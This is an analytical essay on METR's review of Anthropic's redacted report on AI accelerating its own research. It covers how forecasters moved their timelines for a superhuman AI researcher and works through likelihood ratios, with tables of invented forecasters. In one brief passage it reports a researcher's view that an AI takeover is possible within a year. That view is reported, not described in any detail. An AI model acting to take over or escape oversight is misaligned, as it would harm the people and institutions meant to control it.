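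Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

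Naam called the secrecy irresponsible and contrasted it with the detailed data that OpenAI had published. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of runaway progress who thought the report was missing too much. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and is far more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

A forecaster can infer very little from the redactions themselves. Anthropic would want to hide a powerful new method, but it would also want to hide ordinary trade secrets before selling shares to the public, which it planned to do later in November.

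Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

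The public statement was true, but it would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.2. METR concluded that the statement understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

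### Who moved, and how far

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo moved from about the end of 2028 to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The group calculates that a speed-up of this size is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August it had judged overall progress to be slower than in the scenario.

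The group used several methods to get a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing promising ideas) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
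| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress can sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last date becomes later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this rules out many of the fastest-growing runs. The group tried to explain why its model had given the November figure such a low probability, but could not reach strong conclusions. It is therefore relying on the most extreme runs of a model that had recently appeared to fail, which is a good reason to treat February 2027 with caution.

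Paul Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Based on METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, she also thought that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

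Neither statement shows how much its author's view changed. Christiano's "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 30%, and Cotra may not believe what she says the evidence naively implies. Mother Jones notes that most people with such fears still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast very little. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also thinks forecasters should have done much of their updating months ago, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their progress.

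There was public evidence before November. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's claim that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, he concluded that AI had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagreed. In September, Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 was also public before METR's report. Kokotajlo made his 4% forecast in August, before the September estimate, so someone who had followed all these figures should have found 1.9 much less surprising than his forecast suggests.

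### From benchmark scores to a date

METR measured how fast benchmark scores were rising at Anthropic, but the forecasts that changed most were about when AI will replace human researchers. A forecaster has to make several further judgements to infer that date from the rise in scores.

One is about the cause of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. They left open how much was due to AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause, and spending also goes to staff, data and experiments. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

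She must also decide whether gains on well-specified tasks carry over to choosing what to research, which can't be checked against known answers. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI and Google are a good reason to doubt that they carry over fully. But METR noted that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Finally, the acceleration has to continue. If the pace stayed at 1.9 times the old one, the next 14 months would bring a little over two years of progress at the old pace. Someone who thought in October 2025 that a superhuman AI researcher was five years away at the old pace should count about 1.9 of those years as done by October 2026. Without further acceleration, the other 3.1 years of progress would take about 20 months, until the middle of 2028. To expect it in 2027, she would have to think that the pace will rise again or that the distance was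 shorter than she first thought.

### How many independent sources there are

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models for free and depends on their permission for inside access. It disclosed that one of the report's authors had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. It had also acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

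METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because of a weak staff survey. According to Mowshowitz, METR also hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

METR's judgement is therefore fairly independent of Anthropic, but the index scores, staff polls and automation figures it uses all come from the company. Anthropic's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 are based on the same index, so neither figure independently confirms the other. Most of the methods in the table of dates also start from Anthropic's data, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate sources would be.

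The reactions to the report also overlap. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead share a model and wrote the same post. Cotra works for METR, and she and Christiano are married. If METR's report has a likelihood ratio of 3, it takes a forecaster from 20% to 43%, but counting these five people as five more reports of the same strength would take the forecaster to 99.5%. Some of them have knowledge of their own, and Christiano may know things about OpenAI that outsiders don't. But unless they say what that knowledge is, the forecaster can't give it much weight.

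### A likelihood ratio of 6

Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and now gives 60%. Her odds have risen sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2. If METR's report is her only reason for the change, she must think its findings were six times as likely if the milestone will arrive by then as if it won't.

Lifland's move was probably about this large. Lifland and colleagues show that in August he gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. He is unlikely to have given a superhuman AI researcher much more than a 20% chance by the end of 2027, and a median in 2027 means at least 50% by then. The group had other reasons to move, so METR's report didn't have to account for the whole ratio. If those reasons were independent of the report and together doubled his odds, the report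 only had to supply a ratio of 3.

Whether the report can supply 6 depends on what else the forecaster believes. In the table, a "real speed-up" means that AI is making Anthropic's progress at least 1.7 times as fast. The four forecasters and their probabilities are invented. Each starts with a 20% probability that the speed-up is real, and thinks METR had an 80% chance of reporting one this large if it was.

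| Forecaster | Chance of a real speed-up if the milestone comes by the end of 2027 | Chance if it doesn't | Chance that METR reports one that isn't real | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected little speed-up, trusts the estimate | 90% | 10% | 5% | 5.8 | 59% |
| Expected little speed-up, doubts the estimate | 90% | 10% | 20% | 2.8 | 42% |
| Thought a speed-up fairly likely either way | 95% | 50% | 10% | 1.7 | 30% |
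| Expected a speed-up either way | 95% | 80% | 20% | 1.1 | 22% |

The first forecaster gets close to 6, but her 5% is hard to defend because including other developers' models cuts the overall estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. The last forecaster's 80% is also hard to defend, because few published forecasts predicted that AI would be speeding up progress this much by now unless full automation was close. Reasonable people can end up anywhere from about 25% to 55%. Someone who already moved in September because of Anthropic's own figures should be near the bottom of that range.

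Kokotajlo's 4% doesn't justify a larger ratio, because it shows only that the result was unlikely under his model. An unlikely result can also mean that the measurement is wrong. Suppose he still gave a real speed-up a 4% chance just before the report, and that METR had an 80% chance of reporting a speed-up if it was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. After the report, the speed-up would be only 25% likely to be real. If the public figures from September and October had already raised his 4% to 20%, the report would raise it to 67%.

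### OpenAI's figures

Later in November, OpenAI published research on how much AI was speeding up its own work. According to Mother Jones, which considered the data richer than those in METR's report, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. OpenAI's researchers still found AI valuable, and many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

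This is the nearest thing so far to an independent check. If heavy use of AI were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI should probably have seen a large increase too. Its small increase fits Naam's suggestion that Anthropic was partly catching up. Suppose the first forecaster in the table thinks a small increase at OpenAI was half as probable if a superhuman AI researcher is coming by the end of 2027 as if one isn't. She should then go from 59% back to 42%. If she instead thinks it was 80% as probable, because only one company needs to build such a system and Anthropic may simply be ahead, she should go only to 54%.

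In his reply to METR, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. A forecaster can decide before reading it how she will react. Suppose she is at 40% and thinks it 70% likely that Anthropic will put the speed-up from AI at 1.5 or more. If a figure that high would move her up to 43%, a lower one must move her down to 33%. Both moves are small because Anthropic will analyse much of the data that METR has already seen.
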